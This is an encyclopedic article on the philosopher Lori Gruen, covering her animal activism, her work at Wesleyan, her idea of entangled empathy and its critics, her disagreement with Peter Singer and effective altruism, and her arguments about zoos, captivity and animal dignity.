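# Lori Gruen: career, animal ethics and criticism of effective altruism

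## From animal activism to a chair at Wesleyan

Lori Gruen is an American philosopher who works on animal ethics and feminist theory. She joined Wesleyan University in Connecticut in 2000. Her best-known idea is entangled empathy, the skill of using both feeling and reasoning to understand another's situation from within a relationship and work out how to respond. She has also written about zoos, laboratories and prisons. In 2023, she, Carol J. Adams and Alice Crary edited a volume of essays against effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of giving money or time that do the most good.

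Gruen's work matters mainly as a long attempt to start animal ethics from the relationships people already have with animals. Most of the well-known arguments in the field start instead from a general principle about suffering or rights. She knew these older arguments well. Before she earned her doctorate, she spent years as an animal activist and wrote a book with Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work did much to inspire effective altruism.

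### Colorado, Arizona and Washington

Gruen earned a BA in philosophy at the University of Colorado Boulder in 1983. An undergraduate class in animal ethics drew her to the subject. She told Perry in a 2019 interview, *The Future of Animal Studies*, that she had "no idea" until then how society treated animals. As a graduate student at the University of Arizona, she organised a protest against experiments on greyhounds at the university's medical center. Gruen and four others refused to leave and were arrested and carried away. In 2022 she told VINE Sanctuary, an animal sanctuary in Vermont, that the protest was fairly typical of the direct action of the early 1980s.

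After a year at Arizona, she left graduate school for activism in Washington, DC, where she estimates she stayed for about six years. She worked for several animal organisations and for groups that helped homeless women and their companion animals.

Her first book, *Animal Liberation: A Graphic Guide* (1987), written with Singer and illustrated by David Hine, takes its name from Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), which gave the modern animal movement much of its philosophy. Singer is a utilitarian, meaning he believes the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, with everyone's well-being counted equally. The part of this view that matters most for animals is impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, no matter who has them or how close that individual is to the person deciding.

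Singer argues that any creature that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that equal interests deserve equal weight. Species is no better a reason than race or sex for giving one of them less. So a pig's pain counts as much as the same amount of pain in a human, and a farm that causes a great deal of it needs a proportionate justification. Singer does not conclude that pigs and people should be treated identically, since their interests differ in many ways. The argument does not require readers to like animals or to have met any, which is a large part of its appeal to campaigners, who mostly address strangers.

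Gruen has remained concerned with suffering, but she objects to what this kind of argument leaves out. She developed this objection after returning to Boulder in 1989. She told Perry that she went back because she wanted to work in feminist philosophy, and she completed her PhD in 1994.

Two bodies of feminist thought inform everything she has written since. One is ecofeminism, the view that the domination of women, animals and nature are connected forms of domination that should be understood and opposed together. The Quinnipiac Chronicle's *Philosophy scholar discusses humanity’s relationship with animals at QU* reported a lecture at Quinnipiac University in which Gruen argued that people rank humans above all other animals, and that dominant groups then use the same kind of ranking to push other humans down. In her view, treating animals as disposable and treating some people as disposable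 are therefore deeply linked. It is easier to show that the two rankings are alike than that one sustains the other, but ecofeminists need something like the second claim to argue that the struggles belong together.

Gruen flatly rejects the common criticism that ecofeminists believe women are by nature closer to the earth. She told VINE Sanctuary that ecofeminists share attention to context and, fundamentally, care, but no overarching principle that settles how to act.

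The ethics of care is a feminist approach that starts from relationships, dependence and attention to particular individuals, not from general principles. In the same conversation, Gruen gave an example from the sanctuary's herd. When asked what cows want, she asks which cows. Rosie had lost many calves during her years at a dairy, and the staff thought she was shy until, after about six months, she began walking up to visitors and playing practical jokes. They decided that she had been depressed. A general account of bovine welfare would have missed this. But somebody drafting a rule for millions of dairy cows cannot spend six months getting to know each one, and a utilitarian will say that generalising is the only way to help animals on that scale.

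Another worry is that an ethics built on relationships will favour nearby animals. Gruen replies that relationships can be distant. Growers clear orangutan habitat to produce palm oil, which many vegan products contain, so a shopper who buys those products is in a bad relationship with orangutans. Gruen thinks this framing also has a practical advantage, because people who see that they are in a bad relationship already want to mend it.

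### Teaching posts, Hypatia and the second book with Singer

Gruen taught at the University of British Columbia in 1991–92, before finishing her doctorate. Between 1994 and 1999 she held posts at Lafayette College, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Stanford University. Her publications in those years went beyond animal ethics. She edited a reader in environmental philosophy with Dale Jamieson (1994) and a collection on sex, morality and the law with George Panichas (1997).

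Wesleyan appointed her assistant professor in 2000. She became chair of the philosophy department in 2010 and William Griffin Professor of Philosophy in 2015, and she has held joint appointments in environmental studies, in feminist, gender and sexuality studies, and in science in society. She published the introductory textbook *Ethics and Animals* in 2011, *The Ethics of Captivity* and an ecofeminist collection she edited with Adams in 2014, and *Entangled Empathy* in 2015.

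Gruen continued to work with Singer after her turn to feminist philosophy, although they disagreed over method. In 2007, twenty years after the graphic guide, she, Singer and the biologist Laura Grabel edited *Stem Cell Research: The Ethical Issues*, a collection on a field whose central controversy was the use of human embryos.

Gruen co-edited *Hypatia*, a leading journal of feminist philosophy, from 2008 to 2010, then served on its board of associate editors until 2015. She edited its twenty-fifth anniversary issue with Alison Wylie. In 2012 she and her Wesleyan colleague Kari Weil edited *Animal Others*, an issue about animals in a journal that had been mostly about people. In 2017 *New York* magazine reported that Gruen was a lead signatory of an open letter asking *Hypatia* to retract an article in which the philosopher Rebecca Tuvel compared transgender and transracial identity. The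 journal's editor-in-chief stood by the article.

Gruen's prison teaching also began with animal activism. A lawyer asked her to teach political philosophy to a woman who was in prison for her part in a campaign against Huntingdon, an animal-testing company, and who needed the course for a master's degree. Gruen agreed, and then looked for a way to teach in prisons without relying on individual requests. Some Wesleyan students wanted a formal programme, and in 2009 she helped to start the university's Center for Prison Education and became the first chair of its faculty advisory committee. According to Tremain (2025), in *Dialogues on Disability*, she has since taught many courses at Cheshire, a maximum-security prison for men, and at York, a women's prison, where students can work towards university degrees.

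### Wesleyan Animal Studies

Animal studies is broader than animal ethics. Its scholars come from literature, history, anthropology, law and the sciences as well as philosophy, and they examine how people live with, depict and use animals. Gruen told Perry in 2019 that the field had barely existed twenty years earlier. She wanted to build it up as others had built up women's studies and environmental studies, and complained that universities still offered only scattered classes.

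Gruen helped found Wesleyan's animal studies programme. VINE Sanctuary calls her a co-founder and Tremain calls her the "founding coordinator", but neither names another founder. The other founder was very likely Weil, then a visiting professor of letters. In September 2010, the university's announcement, *New Academic Partnership, Fellowship Advances Animal Studies* (Pesci, 2010), reported that a new summer fellowship hosted by Gruen and Weil would mark "the launch of Wesleyan Animal Studies".

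The programme's starting date is less clear. *University Introduces Global South Asian Studies Major, Animal Studies Minor*, an article in the student newspaper The Wesleyan Argus, dates the programme to 2007 and describes it as the only one in the country at the time. In 2022 Gruen said she had been working with other faculty, visitors and postdoctoral researchers for almost fifteen years, which also points to about 2007. Probably the teaching came first and the name and public launch followed three years later.

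The fellowship came from the Animals and Society Institute, a non-profit research body in Michigan that had placed it at four other universities since 2007. Wesleyan hosted it every summer from 2011 to 2015, according to Wesleyan Animal Studies' *ASI-WAS Human-Animal Studies Fellowship Program*, and paid scholars a stipend to live on campus for several weeks of workshops and guest lectures. The first year also included a conference on feminism and animals, "Sex, Gender, Species", which Drake and Pesci announced for that February.

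Two of the seven fellows of 2012 show the range of work. Wesleyan University's *Sarah Hann ’95 and Harlan Weaver ’99* (2012) describes Hann, a veterinarian, as challenging the assumption that farming should keep supplying a growing population with large amounts of cheap animal products. She also worried about making food unaffordable for working families. Weaver, who studied pit bulls, argued that laws banning dogs by breed attribute bites to the dog's nature and ignore its past behavior and how its owner has treated it.

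From 2014, undergraduates could take animal studies courses as a listed cluster, but the cluster did not appear on their degrees. In February 2022, Gruen and Elan Abrell, who teaches environmental studies, proposed a minor. Ava Purdue, a student, asked in a letter of support what a "cluster" was supposed to mean on a transcript, according to The Wesleyan Argus' *University Advances Voting on Animal Studies Minor Proposal*. The university announced the minor in spring 2023, and Purdue was in the first class to graduate with it. She went on to write a master's thesis on the welfare of sanctuary animals.

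Wesleyan University's animal studies minor requires five courses and an internship or comparable summer experience. The only compulsory course is Gruen's "Humans, Animals, and Nature". The catalogue entry, *Animal Studies Minor*, also lists courses on animal law, animal minds, animals in cities and the psychology of prejudice, among others.

Tremain's interview gives a fair picture of how Gruen teaches it. Students read Martha Nussbaum, who holds that a just society must give animals the chance to exercise the capabilities characteristic of their species. Gruen then argues that biologists draw the lines between species to answer particular scientific questions, so a species cannot set the standard for how a body ought to work, and that ethicists who use it that way bring in a prejudice against disability. The class next discusses *Beasts of Burden* by Sunaura Taylor, a writer on disability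 and animals, and chickens bred to grow breasts so heavy that their legs often cannot carry them. Taylor asks what "healthy" could mean for a chicken when every chicken lives in conditions that disable it.

Gruen admits that parrots are a difficult case for this position. A wild parrot that can no longer fly seems to have lost part of its being, and it is hard to explain that loss without referring to what parrots typically do. But many parrots born in captivity have never learned to use their wings. Her provisional answer is to protest against the conditions that cause the loss without calling the bird abnormal. Nussbaum's defenders could fairly ask how anyone can identify those conditions without some idea of what the animal could otherwise have done. Gruen says she is still "circling around" the idea.

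Gruen told VINE Sanctuary that some students become veterinarians or animal lawyers, while others work in sanctuaries, for animal organisations or in the arts and media. This is a teacher's impression, and she gave no figures. These careers match the four areas in which the 2022 proposal offered internships: animal care and conservation, policy and law, art and media, and veterinary work.

### Retirement plans and work in progress

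In January 2025 Gruen received a Distinguished Philosopher of the Year award at the eastern meeting of the American Philosophical Association. Crary spoke about her work, and the philosopher Sally Haslanger read from letters that incarcerated students had written supporting her nomination.

Gruen used the occasion to criticize philosophical training. She argued that philosophers learn to detach themselves from the feelings and points of view that people need to solve actual problems rather than imagined ones. She also thought they fail to notice that a theoretical framework often shapes the problem it is supposed to interpret. Her remedy was to put the experience of imprisonment, racism, gender oppression and disability at the front of ethics and political philosophy.

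At the same session she announced that she would take early retirement at the end of 2025. She told Tremain that she would keep teaching and advising in Connecticut's prisons and wanted to write for a wider public. She was working on two books. One, with the working title *Looking at Zoos*, tells stories of captive animals from the animals' perspective, as far as she can. The other is a new version of entangled empathy. She thought she had a lot more to say about the subject than she had put into her short 2015 book.

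## Entangled empathy as an alternative to impartial arguments

Gruen has described herself as an unusual sort of consequentialist. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and utilitarianism is the best-known such theory. Mediamatic's *Lori Gruen*, an undated profile, switches from "she" to "my" mid-sentence, so Gruen presumably wrote it. There she commits first to the view that ethics should aim mainly at enhancing well-being, and second to justice, particularly in areas that other writers on justice have set aside. Singer could accept both commitments, but he and Gruen disagree about impartiality.

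### Relationships before principles

In 1999 Gruen contributed the essay "Must Utilitarians Be Impartial?" to *Singer and His Critics*, in which a dozen philosophers criticised Singer and he replied. The reviewer in *Peter Singer*, a Times Higher Education article, thought Singer defended himself well.

Gruen connected utilitarian impartiality with universalisability, the requirement that a moral principle apply to everyone in the same position. This requirement allows the principle that all parents may favour their own children, even though it seems to rule out favouring one child because she is the speaker's daughter. A utilitarian therefore needs some further reason to insist on giving everyone's interests equal weight.

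Kuhse, Singer and Rickard (1998) had already offered feminist critics a compromise in *Reconciling impartial morality and a feminist ethic of care*, which distinguished two levels of moral thinking. As Samuelsson (2015) explains in *Partisk vs. opartisk moral*, they held that only impartial thinking is legitimate in itself, but that partial thinking can be a justified means to impartial ends. Parents may devote themselves to their own children, for example, if children in general do better that way. Gruen goes further by treating relationships as the place where ethical claims arise, so these claims need no impartial justification.

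Her textbook *Ethics and Animals* (2011, second edition 2021) is more cautious. She thanks Singer and Jamieson as her original teachers and declines to defend a single theory, because she thinks many conflicts of value have no obvious solution. She is open about her own view that animals' lives matter. Each chapter opens with a case or two, and she warns against moving theory too far from practice. She knows vegetarians who experiment on animals and vegans who support regular killing in animal shelters.

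The book covers farming, experiments, conservation and activism, as well as captivity, where Gruen discusses what she calls wild dignity. The chapter on food takes up replaceability, the argument that painlessly killing a contented animal does no harm overall if an equally contented one takes its place. The argument poses a problem for any view that counts only total well-being, because such a view treats equally contented pigs as interchangeable. Gruen told VINE Sanctuary that asking how to treat animals is different from seeing oneself in a relationship with them.

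*Ecofeminism*, the collection she edited with Adams in 2014, has one section on feeling and another on context. The second edition added seven essays and a section on climate. Gruen explains context using the ecofeminist Marti Kheel's phrase "truncated narratives", a criticism of moral problems presented without their history. For example, someone who asks whether a laboratory may kill a dog to find a cure leaves out how the dog got there and who decided to look for the cure by experimenting on dogs. Gruen also sees care as political and collective, not only as kindness between individuals.

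### How entangled empathy works

In her 2015 book, Gruen defines entangled empathy as "caring perception focused on attending to another's experience" of well-being. Acampora (2023), in *The Affective Turn in Animal Ethics*, gives a useful chapter-by-chapter account. Gruen describes a skill that people can perform badly and improve with practice.

Entangled empathy starts when someone recognises a relationship that already exists. Gruen counts eating an animal as a relationship with it, as well as friendship and ownership. She adds that relationships partly make people who they are. She takes this idea from Karen Barad, a feminist philosopher and physicist who argues that individuals emerge from their entanglements rather than existing before them. Much of Gruen's practical advice depends only on the weaker claim that shoppers affect distant animals, which a reader can accept without accepting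 Barad's metaphysics.

The empathiser then tries to take the other's perspective. In Acampora's summary, she notices what is relevant in the situation, imagines the other's point of view, judges the other's state of mind, and works out which features matter morally. She uses feeling and reasoning together throughout. She also stays aware of the difference between herself and the other, because otherwise she will mistake her own wishes for the animal's.

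Gruen listed practical questions in *Expressing Entangled Empathy* (2017), which Federica Basaglia translated into Italian as *Esprimere il coinvolgimento empatico*. How did people raise this animal? What do animals of her kind typically do, and can she do it here? Can she be alone if she wants, or choose her companions and her meals? Do those choices matter to her in particular? Asking what is typical is slightly at odds with Gruen's view that a species cannot set the standard for how a body ought to work, though here she uses typical behavior as evidence about one animal.

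Empathisers make factual mistakes when they overestimate or underestimate what the other is going through. Gruen recommends better self-knowledge to correct overestimation and better knowledge of the other to correct underestimation. She also suggests consulting scientists and advocates who have experience of the animals. Other mistakes are ethical. Some people choose not to look, or switch off their empathy because they fear seeming weak. Others burn out, and Gruen advises them to step back and look after themselves.

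The possibility of correction is also why Gruen limits entangled empathy to sentient beings. The philosopher Val Plumwood wanted to extend empathy to plants and other parts of nature by attending to their natural ends. Gruen thinks people can love and protect a forest, but a forest has no point of view, so no one could check their guesses about it.

The last step is to decide what response the situation calls for, if any.

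Emotional contagion requires none of this work. In an example from Cherry (2017), in *What an [En]tangled Web We Weave*, a baby who hears other babies crying may start to cry too, without knowing why they are upset. Sympathy, as Gruen uses the word, is concern from the outside about something bad that has happened to someone else. The sympathiser need not share any feeling or change her outlook. Entangled empathy also covers another's pleasure and contentment.

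This way of dividing the words is contentious. Acampora thinks Gruen has confused sympathy with pity, since "sympathy" originally meant feeling with someone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*, philosophers frequently use "sympathy" for the response that leads to helping, and often use "empathy" for a fairly neutral way of gathering information. Gruen nearly reverses this, because she thinks empathy moves people more than sympathy does.

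### Orangutans and a chimpanzee called Emma

Gruen's main example of a distant relationship is the one palm oil creates between shoppers and orangutans. In *What Motivates Us to Change What We Eat?*, an essay in *The Philosopher*, she writes that more than 6,000 orangutans die each year in Indonesia's forests and that they have lost over 80% of their habitat there. She has never met a wild orangutan, but palm oil is in everyday products such as shampoo and margarine.

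A shopper who applies the method must first notice this connection, which a vegan label may have hidden. She then has to learn what the loss of forest means for an animal who feeds and nests in trees, and she will probably have to correct her first impression. Finally, she looks for a way to avoid making the relationship worse.

The last step is harder than the example suggests because oil palms yield far more oil per hectare than soybeans or rapeseed. Replacing palm oil with another oil could therefore require more land and harm other animals. Empathy may make a shopper want to know this, but she needs agricultural data and a way to compare harms to decide what to buy.

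Emma was a young chimpanzee whom humans had reared and later introduced to a group of adult chimpanzees. When Gruen visited the facility, she already had what she calls an idealised relationship to Emma as a "smart" chimpanzee. Emma wanted to be close to Gruen from the moment they met. Gruen was surprised that such a different animal could bring out feelings she had associated with close human relationships, and the experience changed how she thought about chimpanzees she would never meet.

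Getting to know Emma, unlike reading descriptions of chimpanzee intelligence, introduced Gruen to a particular animal who could act towards her and upset her expectations. Her theory requires that kind of correction. But Emma had grown up among people, so her interest in a human visitor reveals little about what wild chimpanzees want, and Gruen would have to go back to the scientists to learn that.

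### Whether arguments change what people eat

Gruen thinks the two standard kinds of argument in animal ethics have failed to motivate people. Utilitarians such as Singer weigh suffering against pleasure. Others, such as the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, hold that an animal's life has value for the animal, and that benefits to others cannot justify taking it. Singer and Korsgaard both stopped eating animals, but Gruen says hardly anyone else follows, because the arguments pull people away from the relationships and projects that give their lives meaning.

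Her evidence is a survey in which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asked professors in five US states to rate regularly eating the meat of mammals on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good. Sixty per cent of ethicists rated it morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet about 38% of professors in every group, including 37% of ethicists, had eaten the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal. Gruen concludes that something must be wrong with the type of argument.

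The survey shows a large gap between what ethicists believe and what they eat, but not that a different appeal would have closed it. Many of these professors presumably love their dogs or cats and still eat pork. The survey also did not track anyone before and after they encountered an argument.

Schwitzgebel later found evidence that ethics classes can change behavior, in a study with Bradford Cokelet and Singer. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, charitable giving. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat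 and stayed at 52% in the control group. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group.

This is better evidence than the survey because the researchers used a control group and did not rely on self-reported meals. It counts against the claim that ethical argument has no effect on behaviour. The drop was modest, though, and the researchers tracked only campus purchases. They also could not separate the effect of the article from that of the discussion or the video, and a video may work by arousing something close to empathy.

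No comparable trial has tested entangled empathy. Cherry points to experiments by the psychologist C. Daniel Batson, who told some participants to imagine how another person felt and others simply to pay attention to the information. The first group was notably willing to help, even when leaving would have been easy. That is encouraging for Gruen, but the participants were responding to one human being, and nobody asked them to give up meat.

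### The Hypatia symposium

Three philosophers questioned Gruen about the book at a 2016 meeting of the American Philosophical Association, and *Hypatia* published their papers with her reply in 2017. All three thought she had built a great deal into one concept, and she admitted that she had packed a lot into a short book.

In *Commentary on Entangled Empathy by Lori Gruen* (2017), Cherry and Meyers both raised the problem of the empathetic torturer, which Cherry takes from Nussbaum. A skilled torturer knows what hurts his victim, so understanding another's feelings cannot be enough to make someone good. Cherry suspected that compassion and sympathy supplied the moral part of Gruen's idea, and wondered why Gruen had not named it after them. Meyers also preferred sympathy, because she thinks feeling with someone includes concern for their welfare.

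Gruen replied that feeling with someone can be a mistake. A person who feels disgust at homosexuality may be sincerely upset, but nobody ought to share the feeling. She accepted Cherry's suggestion that entangled empathy can activate other emotions, and added that it can correct them. The torturer reads his victim accurately but ignores her well-being and never examines the values behind what he is doing, so Gruen denies that he has entangled empathy. Her answer is consistent, but it makes care part of the definition of entangled empathy, so the concept cannot explain why anyone cares.

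Meyers raised a related point about well-being. A psychotherapist tries to understand a violent patient without adopting his goals, and to persuade him that relationships without violence are better. According to Basaglia's introduction to the Italian translation, Meyers thought this required an objective account of what is good for people. Otherwise two members of a violent culture could empathise with each other and become more confident in their violence. Gruen said she had left the notion of well-being open on purpose, but agreed that empathisers must examine the values they inherit from their culture. To reject some of those values, however, they need a standard, which an open notion of well-being may not supply.

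Debes (2017), in *Understanding Others in an Alienating World*, was more sympathetic to the project but doubted that Gruen had described her opponents fairly. Hume and Adam Smith put feeling at the centre of morality, and even Mill and Kant did more than apply rules mechanically. In her reply, Gruen relied on Iris Murdoch, who compared the moral agent of standard theories to a shopper looking over the goods and picking one. The comparison describes one picture of choice well, but it does not show that Hume or Mill held that picture.

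Debes also thought Gruen set an implausible standard for success, because people interpret animals through human concepts and an animal cannot confirm the interpretation. Debes argued that the standard might even be dangerous among humans, since dominant groups tend to decide which interpretations count as normal. Gruen answered that trying to understand fully is different from succeeding, and that the effort usually yields only a glimpse. She added that people at the margins of a society often understand those at its centre better than the reverse. Basaglia thinks Debes overlooked the book's chapter on error.

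Gruen took the worry about race seriously. In her book she discusses a wealthy Black family whose son heard a racial slur at his Connecticut boarding school. Administrators did little when his father complained. Gruen concedes that white people in a racist culture cannot grasp the weight of racism. She also considers Frank Wilderson's argument that slavery placed Black people outside the web of relationships, so that empathy with them is a deception. She replies that nothing lies outside relationships and that racism is itself a terrible relationship. She acknowledged that she still needed a stronger account of what a relationship is.

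The critics all questioned how entangled empathy moves people to act. Gruen had argued that since others partly make us who we are, we have reason to improve our relationships with them. Meyers objected that this derives a duty from a theory about what selves are. Cherry did not believe that reflection moves people any more reliably in Gruen's theory than in Kant's. She imagined tired friends in Central Park who refuse a carriage ride because the horses look thirsty and overworked. She argued that reflection on their relationship with horses only partly explains their refusal, because the friends already care about horses. Debes would have dropped motivation from the definition of entangled empathy, leaving a form of attention that people may or may not act on.

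Gruen replied that she had no answer to why anyone should be ethical at all, and that she was writing for people who already want to act well. For them, she argued, the usual contrast between selfish and altruistic motives no longer holds once they see how deeply others are part of them. Someone who recognises that a relationship is exploitative can no longer believe they are giving loving attention, and so has at least some motive to change.

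This concession weakens her case against Singer. She faulted impartial arguments for failing to move most people, but her own account is also for readers who already care. It may still help those readers more than Singer's does, by showing them relationships they had missed. That would be a smaller advantage, and researchers could test for it.

### Strangers and large numbers

The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz argue that empathy is a poor guide to helping strangers because it favours people who are close or familiar. Some of the research Cherry reviews supports them. In one brain-imaging study, white and Asian participants responded more strongly to pictures of people from their own group in pain. But Andrew Todd and colleagues ran five experiments on perspective-taking and race and found that people who imagined a Black man's experience of discrimination showed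 less unconscious bias afterwards than people told to stay objective.

Gruen replies that Bloom and Prinz are criticising unreflective empathy. With the philosopher Chris Cuomo, she has argued that people learn to imagine other perspectives in close relationships and can then apply this skill to distant others. Cherry goes further and claims, too optimistically, that entangled empathy cannot be biased, since it reveals that everyone is already part of one's group. Knowing that a stranger belongs to the group does not make her as vivid as a friend, and Gruen observes that people have limited energy for empathy and often direct it towards those nearest to them.

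Distance is probably the easier problem, because Gruen's list of relationships includes enslaved children who harvest cocoa, workers in clothing factories, people displaced by climate change and orangutans. But if almost everyone is in a relationship with almost everyone else, the existence of a relationship cannot determine whom to help first. A campaigner deciding whether to spend a budget on caged hens or orangutans has to compare how many animals each option would help and how badly they are suffering.

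Singer's impartiality is meant for such choices. In *Outsiders* (2004) he defends the view that people owe a stranger as much help as a neighbour's child, unless distance makes the help less certain to arrive. Under the two-level view, he could welcome entangled empathy as a way of learning what animals need, then use impartial reasoning to divide the money. Gruen objects to ranking care below calculation in this way, and she raises the disagreement again in her criticism of effective altruism. She thinks the calculation turns those who suffer into nameless, interchangeable objects of help. The campaigner could reply that the hens left in cages are nameless too, and that most of them will never get any attention except by being counted.

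## Captivity, dignity and the institutions that confine animals

Gruen and Singer can both object to keeping hens in crowded cages, because the hens suffer. The case is harder when an animal is healthy, well fed and free of pain but will never leave her enclosure. Gruen became interested in such animals in the mid-2000s while working with captive chimpanzees. She told Marshall, in *philosophy of captivity*, that she felt "truly conflicted" about them. They were clever and sociable, and some would live to 50 or 60, but they had never learned to survive in the wild and had no safe forest to go to.

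### The Ethics of Captivity

Gruen's *The ethics of captivity* (2014) is a collection of fifteen essays on a subject she thought philosophers had neglected. About half the authors describe a kind of captivity they know well, such as that of dogs, dolphins, elephants, chimpanzees, rabbits, rescued farm animals or prisoners. Five men wrote "Life Behind Bars". Lauren Gazzola, who went to prison over the Huntingdon campaign and is very likely the prisoner Gruen first taught, wrote "Political Captivity". The other authors, mostly philosophers, discuss topics such as domestication, laboratory housing and the breeding of species extinct in the wild.

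Under Gruen's broad definition of captivity, a competent adult is captive when others confine and control her and she relies on them for her basic needs. The philosopher Stephen Blatti objected to an early version because it seemed to make everyone a captive of the Earth. Gruen agreed that captivity requires a captor, or at least an institution designed to confine, and that freedom must be possible.

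Pets are captives under this definition. Gruen includes them because they show how easily people overlook an animal's loss of freedom when they talk about its safety. In the book, Clare Palmer and Peter Sandøe question the common advice to keep cats indoors. An indoor cat may well live longer, but she cannot go where she wants.

Gruen's chapter, "Dignity, Captivity, and an Ethics of Sight", extends the idea of dignity to animals. She argues that captivity damages animals' dignity in ways people often miss, because the institution shapes how people see the captive animal. Her "ethics of sight" is a way of looking that attends to this damage.

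### Captivity without pain

In *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011), an online essay for the National Humanities Center, Gruen asked what would be wrong with captivity if it caused no suffering. Several other academics responded to the essay.

Gruen starts with liberty. Freedom is usually useful because it lets an animal find food, company or shade. Gruen thinks an animal loses something without freedom even if a good keeper provides all of these, because satisfying one's own wants is part of a good life. She compares such a captive to the hero of *The Truman Show*, who lives happily in a town that is really a television set.

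Alasdair Cochrane, a political theorist who also wrote for the 2014 book, thinks this argument fails for most animals. He argues that people have an interest in freedom as such because they can form and revise a plan for their lives. Most animals cannot, so confinement does not harm them in the same way. Gruen concedes that perhaps no other animal has a conception of the good life, but she thinks autonomy requires less than that. Animals store food for later, make and break alliances, and choose whom to spend time with. An animal who does these things directs her own life within the limits of her species, and a captor takes that control away. Gruen told Marshall that this probably doesn't apply to wasps, but that she might not know enough about them.

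Others say that animals are safer with people. A host of the radio programme Philosophy Talk argued, before introducing Gruen as a guest, that animals today are better off in captivity, though his co-host strongly disagreed. Gruen answers this argument in the Marshall interview by saying that slaveholders also claimed their captives were better off. The comparison shows that safety alone cannot justify captivity, but safety still matters when the alternative is a burning forest.

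Two of the academics who replied in 2011 raised more technical objections. Robert Jones doubted that a captive could lose her autonomy and still have all her psychological needs met. If she can't, Gruen's hard case never arises, and captivity is bad for the familiar reason that it leaves needs unmet. The other, whom Gruen addressed as Rob, was probably Robert Streiffer, who wrote the book's chapter on laboratories. He noted that Gruen does not count acting on an addiction as autonomous. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that animals never ask themselves whether they want the desires they have, so perhaps all their desires control them as an addiction would. Gruen promised a response, but the discussion closed before she gave one. She could have said that an addict's craving overrides other things the addict wants, while a chimpanzee's choice of companion usually does not.

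The second part of Gruen's argument is about dignity. She borrows an example from Suzanne Cataldi, who saw a bear in a frilly apron totter round the ring of the Moscow Circus on its hind legs, pushing a toy baby carriage. Gruen shares Nussbaum's intuition that something is wrong here, but doubts that each species has a set of proper functions fixed by nature. In her view, people deny animals dignity when they impose their tastes on them and stop them from controlling their own lives. Some zoo animals throw excrement or masturbate. A keeper who trains them to stop because visitors dislike it is dominating them, even if the training causes no obvious suffering.

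"Wild dignity" is Gruen's term for what wild animals lose in captivity. *Animals in captivity* (2024), a set of course notes on her textbook, explains that wild animals have this dignity when they live their own lives in a world of their own, with a kind of sovereignty over it. Dogs lack wild dignity because they live with people, but Gruen thinks people can still violate a dog's dignity, for example by grooming it to look like a Ninja Turtle.

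The bear presumably did not know it looked ridiculous, so one may fairly ask what dignity could mean to it. Valerie Tiberius pointed out that many dogs seem to enjoy learning silly tricks. She suggested that the real trouble with the circus is its effect on people, who may treat animals worse if they get used to laughing at them. Gruen replied that it is a mistake to focus only on what people get out of their relationships with animals. In a separate reply to Weil, who had asked whether pets lose their dignity, Gruen used an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. If relatives found a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease naked and eating from a bowl like a dog, they would say the nursing home had violated her dignity, even though she could no longer recognise herself or anyone else.

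The example shows that someone can suffer an indignity without being aware of it. But Anderson explains it by the need to make a human body fit for human society, and bears don't need to be presentable. Gruen has to rely instead on the idea that an animal's life is its own to live. This is very close to her argument about liberty, so for wild animals, dignity may not add much to that argument.

Tiberius also asked whether any of this required Gruen to give up consequentialism, since a consequentialist can count liberty and dignity among the good things to promote. Gruen welcomed the suggestion.

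### The gorilla at the Cincinnati Zoo

In May 2016 a small boy fell into the enclosure of Harambe, a 17-year-old western lowland gorilla at the Cincinnati Zoo. Harambe dragged the boy around, and a zoo worker shot the gorilla dead. The boy was unharmed. In *Harambe's Behavior May Have Been Normal Gorilla Play*, Greshko (2016) reported that experts doubted Harambe had been abnormally aggressive but still thought the zoo was right to shoot him. Many people blamed the boy's mother.

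Gruen blamed zoos for the death of Harambe, a gorilla killed after a boy fell into his enclosure. In a Washington Post article, which Wesleyan University's *Gruen Weighs in on Killing of Gorilla at Zoo* reproduces at length, she asked why anyone had to choose between a child and a gorilla. In her argument, Harambe's loss of wild dignity began long before the boy fell in, because however well his keepers looked after him, he spent his life where people had put him, with strangers watching.

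People usually defend zoos by saying that they educate the public and conserve species. On The Diane Rehm Show (2016), Gruen and the director of the National Zoo debated whether such benefits outweigh the risks. Gruen praised the Cincinnati Zoo for funding conservation and hoped it would spend more on wild gorillas, but she argued that large mammals born in captivity, like Harambe, cannot return to the wild. She also argued that seeing a captive gorilla gives visitors a distorted picture of wild ones and encourages them to think that gorillas exist for human purposes. She suggested that families could watch gorillas in an Imax theatre instead.

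Gruen had made a related point about Marius, a two-year-old giraffe whom the Copenhagen Zoo killed in 2014 because his genes were already common among Europe's captive giraffes. *Gruen Edits New Book on The Ethics of Captivity* (Robichaud, 2014) reports that the zoo fed Marius to its lions and later killed four of the lions to make room for a new male. Gruen thinks zoos that treat individual animals as disposable may undermine conservation, because the same attitude helped to endanger wild animals.

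Gruen's case is stronger for gorillas than for some other species. She told Marshall that ideal captivity might be justified if it could lead to reintroduction, but that this was "no longer realistic". That seems too sweeping, because zoos helped to breed Arabian oryx and California condors and return them to the wild after both had disappeared there. Zoo visitors also help to pay for the conservation work she praises, and an Imax film might raise less money.

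A commenter called Rob found another gap in her call to end captive breeding. He had known that other children would wrongly bully his son, but that did not make it wrong to have him. Gruen would need to show that captive animals' lives fall below some acceptable level, and that the reasons for breeding them are too weak to outweigh that.

### Sanctuaries and the last research chimpanzees

Gruen wanted zoos to become more like sanctuaries, where animals live without crowds and their well-being comes first. She accepts that sanctuaries have fences too, and that their staff decide what the animals eat and whom they live with. She argues that captivity can be wrong even when ending it would be at least as bad. Chimpanzees released from a laboratory, for example, would probably die. People then have to work out how to do the least wrong, and she proposes that they stop breeding new captives and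 protect the dignity of the existing ones as far as possible.

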